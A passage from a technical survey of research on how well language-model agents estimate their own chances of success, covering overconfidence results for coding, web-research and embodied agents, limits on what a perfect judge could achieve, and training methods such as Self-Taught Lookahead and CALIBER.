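Faulty tests can't fully explain the overconfidence. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks had faulty tests, and every model had solved all 30 without receiving credit, the success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. These are still below their mean estimates of 73%, 77% and 61% for finished patches. Measured discrimination is more sensitive to faulty tests. If 20 of GPT's 65 failures were actually good patches, and the judge rated them like other good patches, a true AUROC of 0.62 would be measured as 0.58.

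Another limit is that Kaddour and colleagues ran the agent only once per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that this is common in tests of agents. They also didn't restart the agent from the checkpoints, so they had no Monte Carlo values with which to check whether a particular estimate was wrong or how well a perfect judge could have done.

A good AUROC is also hard to interpret when each task is run only once. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) lists three reasons a judge might rate a successful run higher: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is nearly over. Comparing runs at the same fraction of their length largely removes the third reason. Separating the first two requires several attempts at each task, so even Gemini's AUROC of 0.64 may reflect only which tasks were easy.

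### When the agent rates itself

Two months earlier, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had put the question to the working agent itself in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same kind, and tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings separately. After every tool call, they told the agent how many of its 70 calls it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with the rest. The prompt specifies both the policy ("you") and the remaining budget, so it is a precise request for a value.

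All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. For four of the ten, the estimate after submission distinguished solved tasks from failed ones significantly better than the first estimate did. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early and then fell below its starting point. They became confident quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Models with reasoning on did no better than the others.

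Claude's estimates rose in this experiment but fell sharply in the later one. The models and tasks differ, but two differences in design may also contribute. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to all later steps, so their late averages include many finished patches. Kaddour and colleagues' checkpoints include only unfinished runs, and their Claude judge became confident again once it was given a complete patch. The agents in the earlier study were also rating work in their own conversation, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers presented as their own.

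Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on such estimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with $1 for a correct solution and a $1 penalty for a wrong one, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. For the most part, each model accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them otherwise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its losses to accept only about half the contracts and began to make money, though its AUROC didn't improve. A model that already has some ability to tell which tasks it can solve can therefore earn more by being more cautious, even if that ability doesn't improve.

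### Newer models and single steps

Later work has repeated parts of this. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found GPT-5.1 agents overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with ECEs from 0.24 to 0.66. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three newer open models Barkan and colleagues' question about how likely they were to succeed, before the models started on two sets of command-line tasks. The large GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set and 15 on the other, and the two models with 9 billion parameters were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On the harder set, all three models gave lower estimates, but their success rates fell by more.

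Suvarna and colleagues ran every task 32 times, which gives a Monte Carlo value for the starting state. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both stated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

No published work appears to have repeated the estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% with newer models. There is some evidence on the simpler question of whether a model can identify what stage a task has reached. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that in customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra named the right stage at every mid-task checkpoint, but only 48% of the time once the task was complete. Low confidence late in a run could therefore come partly from the model failing to recognize that the work is done.

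Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, tried to predict whether an agent's next piece of code would run without an error. The agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.59. A small second model that scored the agent's text reached about 0.77, and they used it to block code that looked likely to fail and make the agent plan again. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of code that failed to run dropped from 21% to 15%, but the share of tasks solved also dropped, from 49% to 44%. They attribute the drop in solved tasks to replanning that didn't rescue the task and to blocked code that would have worked. An error message can also show an agent what to fix, so a step that fails may still raise the chance of success.

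## Research and embodied agents asked throughout a task

Kaddour and colleagues asked about each coding run at three checkpoints. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected a rating at every step from agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, attempted 646 questions eight times each. Of these, 200 came from BrowseComp, whose answers are deliberately hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. Runs were limited to 80 searches and page visits, and averaged 32 steps on BrowseComp and 14 on Humanity's Last Exam.

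### What the agents rated

With each tool call, the agent gave a number from 0 to 100 for its "confidence that this step will yield high-value, relevant information". It was instructed to give a lower number if the query was vague or if similar searches had already failed. This number estimates how useful one action will be, which differs from both the value of the state and confidence in an answer. A first search can be almost certain to return something relevant even if the agent is unlikely to answer the question.

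Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that come closer to asking for value. One asks how likely the agent is to reach the right answer by "continuing along the current solution path", and the other asks much the same question in a separate call. But both prompts limit the question to the current path, which the agent is free to abandon. Suppose a line of search has a 10% chance of leading to the answer, and if it fails, the agent has a 50% chance of finding the answer another way. The right reply to the prompt is 10%, but the value of the state is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Barkan and colleagues' question to coding agents avoided this problem because it covered anything the agent might do with its remaining calls.

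### Weak until the last step

Li and colleagues took runs of at least 11 steps and measured how well the ratings separated those that ended in a right answer from those that didn't. The table gives each model's AUROC, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | 20% of the run | 50% | 70% | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
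| GLM-4.7 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The average was 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, then rose to 0.85 at the last step. Part of this rise may occur because an agent at the last step is usually checking an answer it has found, so asking whether the step will be useful is close to asking whether the answer is right. But this can't be the whole reason, because the two prompts about eventual success gave the same pattern on the one model tested, Qwen3.5-122B.

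Other signals were no better early on. Li and colleagues computed four measures from the model's token probabilities, such as how low a probability it assigned to its own words, and none beat the stated ratings on average at any point. At the end of the run, the last rating beat every version of these measures in 14 of the 15 model-benchmark pairs. Using the lowest rating so far instead of the latest one raised the average at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers trained on all five signals did no better than the stated rating alone.

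The ratings were also high, averaging 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while only 31% of the runs succeeded. Li and colleagues call both averages overconfident. The halfway average may not be, because 77% of the searches may really have returned something relevant. The final average is harder to justify. The ECE there was 0.34, exactly the gap between the average rating and the success rate, which is possible only if no group of ratings averaged below its success rate.

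These numbers would be a poor basis for stopping runs early. Across the benchmarks, about 62 runs in 100 failed. Stopping every run rated below 80 at the halfway point would have ended about 56 of the 100, including 18 that would have succeeded, nearly half of all successes. The same threshold at the last step would have flagged about 30 runs, only one or two of which succeeded.

### Path switching

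Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent gives up its current line of search and tries another. Their example is a BrowseComp question about a man who was a headmaster between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

| Step | What the agent did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70 |
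| 2 | reworded the same search | 65 |
| 3 | switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60 |
| 4 | switched to a search combining all three clues | 55 |
| 5 | opened the Wikipedia page of Francis L. Bartels | 85 |
| 6 | searched for a Nobel laureate among his school's former students | 90 |
| 7 | confirmed the answer | 95 |

The first two ratings are about a line of search that the agent then dropped, so they are weak evidence of how the run would end. The agent gave its lowest rating at step 4, the search that led to the answer. That rating was reasonable given the prompt's instruction to go lower after failed searches, but it would have been a bad reason to stop the run.

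To count switches, the team searched the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, 69.7% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 36.9% of Humanity's Last Exam runs. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches. The true figures are probably higher, because the search found only about three-quarters of the switches in 200 runs that people checked by hand.

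In the five steps before a run's last switch, the correlation between ratings and correct answers stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could produce this pattern by causing both more switches and less informative ratings, so the team split GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs into three groups by how many of the eight attempts had succeeded, and repeated the test on each group.

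| Successes out of 8 | Success rate | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 to 5 | 50.3% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6 to 8 | 90.9% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The pattern held in every group, so difficulty doesn't explain it. But steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, where ratings improve anyway. A fairer comparison would match steps with and without a recent switch by their distance from the end.

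Coding tasks provide a rough test of this explanation, because commands change files and make it harder to start on another approach. On TerminalBench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, the agents switched approaches in only half of their runs, and three models' halfway estimates had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. These results fit the explanation, but the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and the halfway estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected for coding runs were less informative.

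### Reflecting during a run or trying again afterwards

If ratings become useful only at the end, an agent might do better to finish its attempt before deciding whether to start again. Li and colleagues compared two existing methods that act on stated confidence at different times.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) have the agent state its confidence at every step and explain its doubts. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the agent sets aside its planned action, generates several alternatives that address those doubts, and takes the one it proposes most often and most confidently.

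The other method, *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), lets the agent finish and then rate how sure it is that its answer is correct, which at that point is the same as the value. If the rating is too low, the agent starts again. In the version that Li and colleagues used, the prompt lists the earlier answers and asks for a different one. In Ou and colleagues' tests, the method raised the BrowseComp accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 33.8% to 54.5%, with an average of 3.9 attempts per question, while a majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. The retries helped even though the ratings were badly calibrated. Answers rated 90 to 94 were right at most 53% of the time, but those rated below 70 were almost never right, so the order of the ratings was enough to decide which questions to retry. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, however, the method was less accurate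 than a majority vote, at 54.3% compared with 59.9%.

Li and colleagues ran both methods with two models on all three benchmarks, counting every step of reflection and every retry. For about the same number of steps, retrying after completion was more accurate in all six cases, and its accuracy rose with each extra attempt.

This is good evidence for retrying, but the methods differ in more than timing. One method revises a single action, while the other gives the agent a fresh attempt and a list of answers to avoid. The experiment therefore can't separate how much of the gap comes from better ratings at the end and from the advantages of starting over. Testing a method that starts over when confidence falls during a run would help.

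### How well a perfect judge would do

A halfway AUROC of 0.60 sounds like poor judgement, but a judge that knew the exact value of every state might not do much better. Suppose half of all runs have a value of 0.6 at the halfway point and the other half 0.4. In 100 runs, the first group produces 30 successes and 20 failures, and the second produces 20 successes and 30 failures. A randomly chosen success comes from the better group and a randomly chosen failure from the worse one 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. They come from the same group 48% of the time, and these ties count half. The judge's AUROC is

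0.36 + 0.48/2 = 0.60

even though every one of its estimates is exactly right.

If the values are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, successes have a density of 2v at value v, and the share of failures below v is 2v − v². The AUROC is then

∫₀¹ 2v(2v − v²) dv = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

or about 0.83. van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, got the same figure by simulating 100,000 patients whose medical risks were known exactly. When the risks followed a narrow bell curve around 50%, the perfect risk score had an AUROC of only 0.58.

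Both examples are cases of a general formula. Let μ be the average value, and let D be the average difference between the values of two randomly chosen states. A perfect judge has

AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4μ(1 − μ))

At the research runs' success rate of 31%, a perfect judge would score 0.60 if D were about 0.09. The outcome would then be so undecided that two runs picked at random differed by only 9 percentage points, on average, in their chance of success.

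That seems very unlikely here, because the questions differed so much in difficulty. GLM-4.7's success rates on the three groups of BrowseComp questions were 4.8%, 50.3% and 90.9%. If 60% of the questions were in the hard group and 20% in each of the others (these shares are invented), a judge given only each question's group would have an AUROC of 0.91. The real differences between groups are smaller than these rates suggest, because the rates come from the same eight attempts used to sort the questions. But even with true rates of 15%, 50% and 80%, the AUROC would be 0.79. As a run continues, chance events settle some of what was open, so the true chances of success can only move further apart on average. The AUROC ceiling at the halfway point should therefore be at least this high.

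A perfect judge may know things that the transcript doesn't reveal, such as whether the page with the answer exists. Another test shows that the transcripts did contain at least some useful information. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, this monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own ratings. At the end, GLM-4.7's ratings did better, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with the monitor's 0.81.

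Attempts at the *same* question all start with the same value, which is near 0.5 for questions that GLM-4.7 solved three to five times out of eight. If the outcome depends mainly on a lucky search late in the run, the values will still be close together halfway through, and an AUROC of 0.54 may be nearly as good as possible. Hathidara compared tasks and attempts separately for an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The prompt there did ask for the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Over the first three steps, the agent's ratings had an AUROC of 0.83 for ranking tasks but only 0.61 for ranking attempts at the same task. The lower figure could mean either that the agent judged its own attempts poorly or that their outcomes were not yet determined.

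### Restarting from the middle

Monte Carlo values from the same midpoints would distinguish between these explanations. The formula would give the ceiling, and comparing each rating with the measured value would show the agent's error. This is feasible, since twenty continuations from each of 500 midpoints would take 10,000 partial runs, and Li and colleagues' experiment already involved 25,840 full runs.

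Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* that such measurements are possible for coding agents. They repeated a failed run's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment, checked that the results matched, and saved the environment at regular points. From each saved point, they ran the agent many times with its remaining budget. For 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, this took an average of 331 continuations per run. Research agents should be easier to restart, because a search changes nothing and the recorded text contains everything the agent has learned.

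In these coding runs, the outcome was often decided early. The largest drop in value typically came 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The drop usually happened because the agent misdiagnosed the problem while reading code. Shen and colleagues chose only failed runs, on tasks that the agent solved two to six times out of eight, so the results don't show the best a judge could do on a mixed set of runs. Still, a judge that knew the true values could have recognised many of these failures by the halfway point.

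Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, read the transcripts and marked what they judged to be the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at all, and only 7 of their 188 replies named the step with the largest drop. Because the prompt asked about mistakes, the models were judging whether steps were correct, and the results are direct evidence of how far a step's correctness can differ from its value. Part of the mismatch is noise. In simulations, even the full procedure found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time.

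The same experiment included a version of the restart test that the research-agent comparison lacked. Shen and colleagues had the agent abandon a run and start over once its measured value fell well below that of a fresh attempt with the remaining budget. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a measured 26% for continuing. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because choosing points with low measurements also selects some that were low by chance. The team calculated that restarting wherever a language model had marked a mistake would have slightly reduced the success rate, mainly because GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also marked mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. Restarting partway through can therefore work if the value estimates are good enough.

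*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) checked stated confidence against Monte Carlo estimates on a simpler kind of unfinished research. Models were given medical cases and multi-step questions with some of the evidence missing, and ten answers were sampled from each state. Kimi K2.6, also one of the research agents, estimated its chance of answering correctly, and its estimates had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 on three datasets. A version fine-tuned on the measured success rates reached 0.79 to 0.84 on the same states. Much better estimates were therefore possible, and some of the untrained model's weakness was poor self-knowledge.

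Before training, a confidence signal taken from token probabilities also rose with every useful paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable. On questions that need three facts in sequence, the signal was 0.71 when the model had only the first two facts, although the success rate was 0.06. The signal seems to have tracked progress rather than the chance of success.

### Progress and outcome in household tasks

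*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured judgements of progress and outcome separately. Its agents control a simulated body in indoor scenes, using a first-person image and a text description of what is in view. A typical task is to wash one's face and then eat some bread. Eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each attempted the same 100 tasks. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding.

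At each step, the agent listed the requirements it had already met and those it expected to have met by the end. It also reported whether its last action had brought progress, no change or a setback. It gave a confidence for each reply. For the two lists, this is the probability that the list is exactly right, so an agent that is 90% sure it will fail reports high confidence but a low value. Most forecasts were that the agent would meet every requirement, and for those the confidence is a stated value.

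| Judgement | What it depends on | How it changed during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met so far | the present state | overestimates grew, to 10.6–22.0 percentage points late in the run |
| Requirements met by the end | the present state and the agent's later actions | forecasts fell towards the true outcome but stayed too high |

All eight models showed both trends. Yang and colleagues suggest that progress is easy to judge early, when the right answer is usually "none", and harder later, when the agent has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold. The forecasts started near complete success, so they had room to fall as failures accumulated. Some runs were too short to divide into stages, so the late figures come from fewer and longer runs, which may account for part of either trend.

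Even an accurate estimate of progress would be a poor substitute for a value. An agent that has met three of four requirements but has no time left for the fourth has made 75% progress and has zero chance of full success. On these tasks, the progress estimates were also least accurate late in a run, when a decision to stop or ask for help would rely on them most.

Mistakes about single actions carried over into the forecasts. The face-washing task called for bread, but one agent picked up an eggplant and ate it, reporting progress after each action with at least 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating. When agents kept the same forecast after falsely reporting progress, their confidence in it rose on average, but less than after real progress. When they changed the forecast, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage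 points and the forecasts became less accurate.

The confidence ratings still separated right forecasts from wrong ones when agents made them during a run, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. These AUROCs aren't comparable with the research agents' figures, because here an agent that correctly predicts partial failure counts as right. The ratings were also easy to recalibrate on average. A correction like Platt scaling, tested on tasks left out of the fit, cut the ECE of Gemini's forecasts from 0.45 to 0.07. For Gemini's reports on single actions, the correction cut the ECE to 0.0003, but only by giving nearly every report the same confidence. Within a single run, Gemini's original ratings of those reports had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

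## Training a model to state values in words

Li, Shung and Stadie fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on measured success rates and made it much better at stating its chances of success. But measuring those rates takes a lot of work, because someone has to sample many answers from every state and check them all. Other researchers have looked for training signals that take less work to collect. Some train a judge on its own ratings of what comes one step later, which requires no checking. Others use the outcomes of attempts that the model makes during training anyway.

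### Learning from one step ahead

*Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* introduces Self-Taught Lookahead (STL), which trains a judge without outcome labels. Suppose a shopping agent is looking at a page of search results. A fixed policy proposes several actions, such as opening a product. The program carries out each action, and the judge writes a short rationale and a rating for each resulting page. STL then selects the action that led to the best-rated page. It trains the judge to write that action, the page it led to, and the rationale and rating for that page, given only the original page. In later searches, the judge predicts the next page instead of visiting it, and then gives its rating.

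The method closely follows value iteration, a classical algorithm that improves value estimates by repeatedly looking one step ahead. In round k + 1, value iteration sets

V(s) ← max over actions of [ reward + γ × (round-k value of the next state) ]

where γ discounts later rewards. STL sets γ to 1 and leaves out the reward:

V(s) ← max over proposed actions of [ round-k rating of the next state ]

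Both rules take the maximum, so they don't estimate the value of the policy acting alone. If a policy chooses evenly among five actions with success chances of 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, its value is the average, 0.4. STL's target would be 0.9 if the ratings were accurate. The researchers use the judge in a search that always takes the best-rated action, so 0.9 is the right figure for that use.

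The prompt for the untrained judge is less clear about what the judge should rate. It tells the judge to rate how well the last action and page "align with the task" and calls the rating a "correctness score", but it defines the scores by how likely the step is to lead to the right purchase. A 4 out of 10 means a "moderate" likelihood and a 6 means a "high" one, so dividing a score by 10 doesn't give a probability. STL trains the judge to predict later scores on the same scale.

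### What lookahead added to search

The main test was WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B as the judge on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks. On 500 other tasks, the policy proposed five actions at each step and the agent took the one with the highest rating. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

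| Judge | GPT-3.5 as policy | GPT-4o as policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after STL | 36.6% | 40.6% |

The small judge improved by 10 to 15 percentage points and came close to GPT-4o, at about a fifth of the cost. The "39%" in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 26.4% to 36.6%. The paper also reports that STL beat LATS, a tree search that uses the real reward, by 46% to 38%. That comparison is weaker evidence because it covers only 50 tasks and the STL agent had three attempts at each.

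Most of the benefit seems to have come from the text added to the ratings. On 50 tasks, training on the lookahead ratings alone raised the average reward only from 70.0 to 70.9. Adding the next action and page raised it to 74.4, and adding the rationale raised it to 78.3. The ratings came from the judge itself, whereas the pages contained new information about how the shop works. Still, 50 tasks are too few to say how much each part contributed.

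A second round of training undid the gain, and success fell to 26.0%. The judge now had to predict two steps ahead, and its second predicted page often didn't match the real one.

On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several Wikipedia articles, the search found the right answer 61.8% of the time with the STL judge, 56.4% with the untrained one and 57.6% with GPT-4o. In Game of 24, the STL judge matched or beat GPT-4o after four rounds, though on unseen puzzles it got worse at first. The researchers suggest that accurate ratings of finished puzzles took several rounds to improve the ratings of earlier states.

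All of these results measure search performance. The conference abstract of *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* says that STL gives more accurate state values, but better search is only indirect evidence of that. The Game of 24 experiment also included a program that determines exactly whether 24 is still reachable, which the researchers used to find the best possible search result. Comparing the program's output with the judge's rating for each state would directly measure how accurate the ratings are.

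### Can lookahead correct a shared bias?

Lookahead can correct a judge that is less accurate early in a task than late. For example, the Tree of Thoughts prompt mislabelled the numbers 5, 6 and 6 as "likely". Multiplying 5 by 6 leaves 30 and 6, which almost any judge would label "sure". If the policy had proposed that multiplication, STL would make "sure" the target for 5, 6 and 6. For 5, 7 and 8, every operation leaves a pair that can't make 24, so a judge that can assess pairs would supply the correct target, "impossible".

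Lookahead can't correct an error that the judge makes at every step. Suppose the judge rates every state 2 points too high, and the states after five possible actions should be rated 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8. It rates them 5, 6, 6, 8 and 10, so the training target is 10 instead of 8. The excess passes to the earlier state unchanged, and more rounds don't reduce it. In ordinary value iteration, the reward would eventually reveal the error, but STL has no reward, and on WebShop its training searches never press the button that buys the product.

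A judge that overlooks the same requirement on every page, such as the colour of a bed, would also repeat its mistake when evaluating the next page, so the second evaluation would seem to confirm the first. Real pages can correct its predictions of what a click does, but not its criteria for success.

Taking the maximum also biases the result upward, because it favours states that the judge overrated. If five states are equally good and their ratings have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest rating will be 1.16 points too high on average. The researchers average five ratings of each state, which reduces errors that vary from one reply to the next but not errors the judge repeats whenever it sees that page.

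Better search results don't rule out such biases. Adding 2 points to every rating wouldn't change which action the agent takes.

Whether lookahead is worth using therefore depends on how well the judge rates finished work. The research agents' last ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well, so lookahead would have useful information to pass back to earlier steps. GPT-5.2 Codex was overconfident about its finished patches and poor at telling good ones from bad, so lookahead would mostly train it to be overconfident at earlier steps too.

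### Text summaries in place of averages

STL still produces a number, whereas *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expresses the value as text. The team, which includes some of the TS-LLM researchers, argues that a number indicates how good a state is but not why, so it does little to help a policy find a better action.

Their language value function is a written evaluation of what tends to happen when a given policy continues from a state. In the Monte Carlo version, a language model reads several complete continuations, such as games of tic-tac-toe played out from one position, and summarises them. The other version looks one step ahead. An ordinary one-step estimate averages, over several possible moves,

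reward + γ × (value of the next state)

The language version replaces the addition with a prompt that combines a description of the move with the written evaluation of the next position. It replaces the average with another prompt that merges the results for different moves into one evaluation. The team then fine-tunes a model to write such evaluations directly from the position.

Unlike STL, this method can learn from real outcomes, because the continuations and the descriptions of moves can include rewards. It also evaluates what a particular policy will do, not only the best available move. A tic-tac-toe position that is a draw under perfect play may be good against a weak opponent, and an evaluation based on actual games should reflect that. Checking the evaluator against perfect play would count some correct values as mistakes.

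A verbal summary of outcomes doesn't have the statistical guarantees of an average. If the policy wins 9 of 20 games, the average is 0.45, with a standard error of 0.11. A language model might summarise the same games as "balanced", or focus on one heavy loss. Squared-error training moves an ordinary critic's output towards the average outcome, whereas a model trained to imitate summaries learns to reproduce whatever the summariser tends to write, including its mistakes. Calibration is also undefined for a purely verbal evaluation until someone converts it into a probability.

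Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, object that reading many complete continuations is impractical for long tasks. They train the critic to predict short summaries of possible futures. It learns from single steps, combining what happened next with its own summary of the rest. The model then reads several predicted futures and writes a critique of the proposed action. The policy rewrites the action in response, and training makes it more likely to choose the rewritten version from the start. Hong and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the trained critic ranks actions in the same order as their true values. That would be enough to choose between actions, but it doesn't establish that the critic's values are calibrated.

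### CALIBER's two estimates

Unlike STL, *CALIBER*, from the company Cohere, checks a model's stated values against outcomes. It trains the model to state the probability of a correct answer twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it has answered. During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The target for the first estimate is the share of those attempts that succeed, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of the starting state's value from a small sample. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 otherwise. The reward for each estimate falls with its squared distance from the target, and the model also gets a reward for a correct answer.

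The paper calls any other pairing a mismatch, but the two mismatches have different effects. Training the early estimate on the result of a single attempt would only add noise. The best estimate would still be the true chance of success, because the model makes it before it knows how the attempt will go. Training the late estimate on the success rate does more harm. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, the target would be about 0.5 for both its right and wrong answers, even where it could tell them apart.

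The team trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods that train only one estimate. These are the results on 1,000 other problems of the same kind:

| Estimate, and its training target | 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | 30B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
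| Reward for correct answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| Before reasoning, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| After answering, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
| After answering, this answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| After answering, equal mix of both | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
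| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

For the smaller model, CALIBER's ECE is half the best alternative's. For the larger one, several methods do about equally well. Accuracy is 0.9 to 1.6 points lower than with a reward for correct answers alone. The team used the same 1,000 problems to choose which version of each model to report and to evaluate it, so the results for all the trained models may be slightly too favorable.

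CALIBER's scores in the table are for its estimate after answering, so they measure answer confidence. Only the third row scores estimates made before reasoning, and it shows that training can teach a model its overall success rate but almost nothing about which problems it can solve. The 30-billion-parameter model had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.142 it would have got by stating its average accuracy of 82.8% for every problem.

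CALIBER had a similar problem during development, when its early estimates collapsed to a handful of values. All attempts at a problem share the same target, the success rate on that problem. If the model's estimates hardly vary between attempts, the rewards hardly vary either, and the model has little to learn from. The team solved this by training the early estimate alone at first, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger.

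The target in the fourth row doesn't depend directly on whether the particular answer is right, yet the row's AUROC is close to CALIBER's. This suggests that much of the late estimate's discrimination comes from recognising hard problems. On three sets of questions unlike the training problems, the smaller CALIBER model raised its estimate by an average of only 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and lowered it by only 3.6 when it was wrong, so most of the estimate was in place before it began reasoning.

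On those three sets, CALIBER's ECE was the lowest in five of six comparisons. But the smaller model was still badly overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. It answered 5% of them correctly, and its Brier score was 0.163, while stating 5% confidence every time would have scored 0.048.

The team also swapped the two targets. For the larger model, ECE was higher with the swap on all four sets, rising from 0.022 to 0.087 on mathematics. For the smaller model, it was higher on three sets but slightly lower on mathematics (0.024 with the swap, 0.028 without). Only the swapped version was rewarded for correct answers early in training, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

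### Habits that survive training

A squared-error reward is highest, on average, when a model states its honest probability, but training may not teach the model to do so. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the confidence ratings that three open models give before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their ratings clustered at a few high values even when their answers were wrong.

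Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually writes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right but says "95%" in 99 of 100 attempts and "30%" in the other one. The honest reply earns an average of 0.42 more reward. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push towards a reply is proportional to how often the model already gives it. With two possible replies, the push towards "30%" is

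0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42 ≈ 0.004

If the model gave the two replies equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42 ≈ 0.11, about 25 times as strong as when it replies "30%" only 1% of the time. At that 1% rate, there is a 92% chance that "30%" never appears in eight attempts at a problem.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a squared-error reward on its confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly shifted its replies among a few confidence values it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

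The researchers' remedy is a stage of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and the target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the success rate and that attempt's own result, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, and the average over all 50 is still 0.4. The researchers then choose equal numbers of examples for every target value, so that the model gets used to writing low and middling numbers. The model learns to state confidence from all the attempts, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

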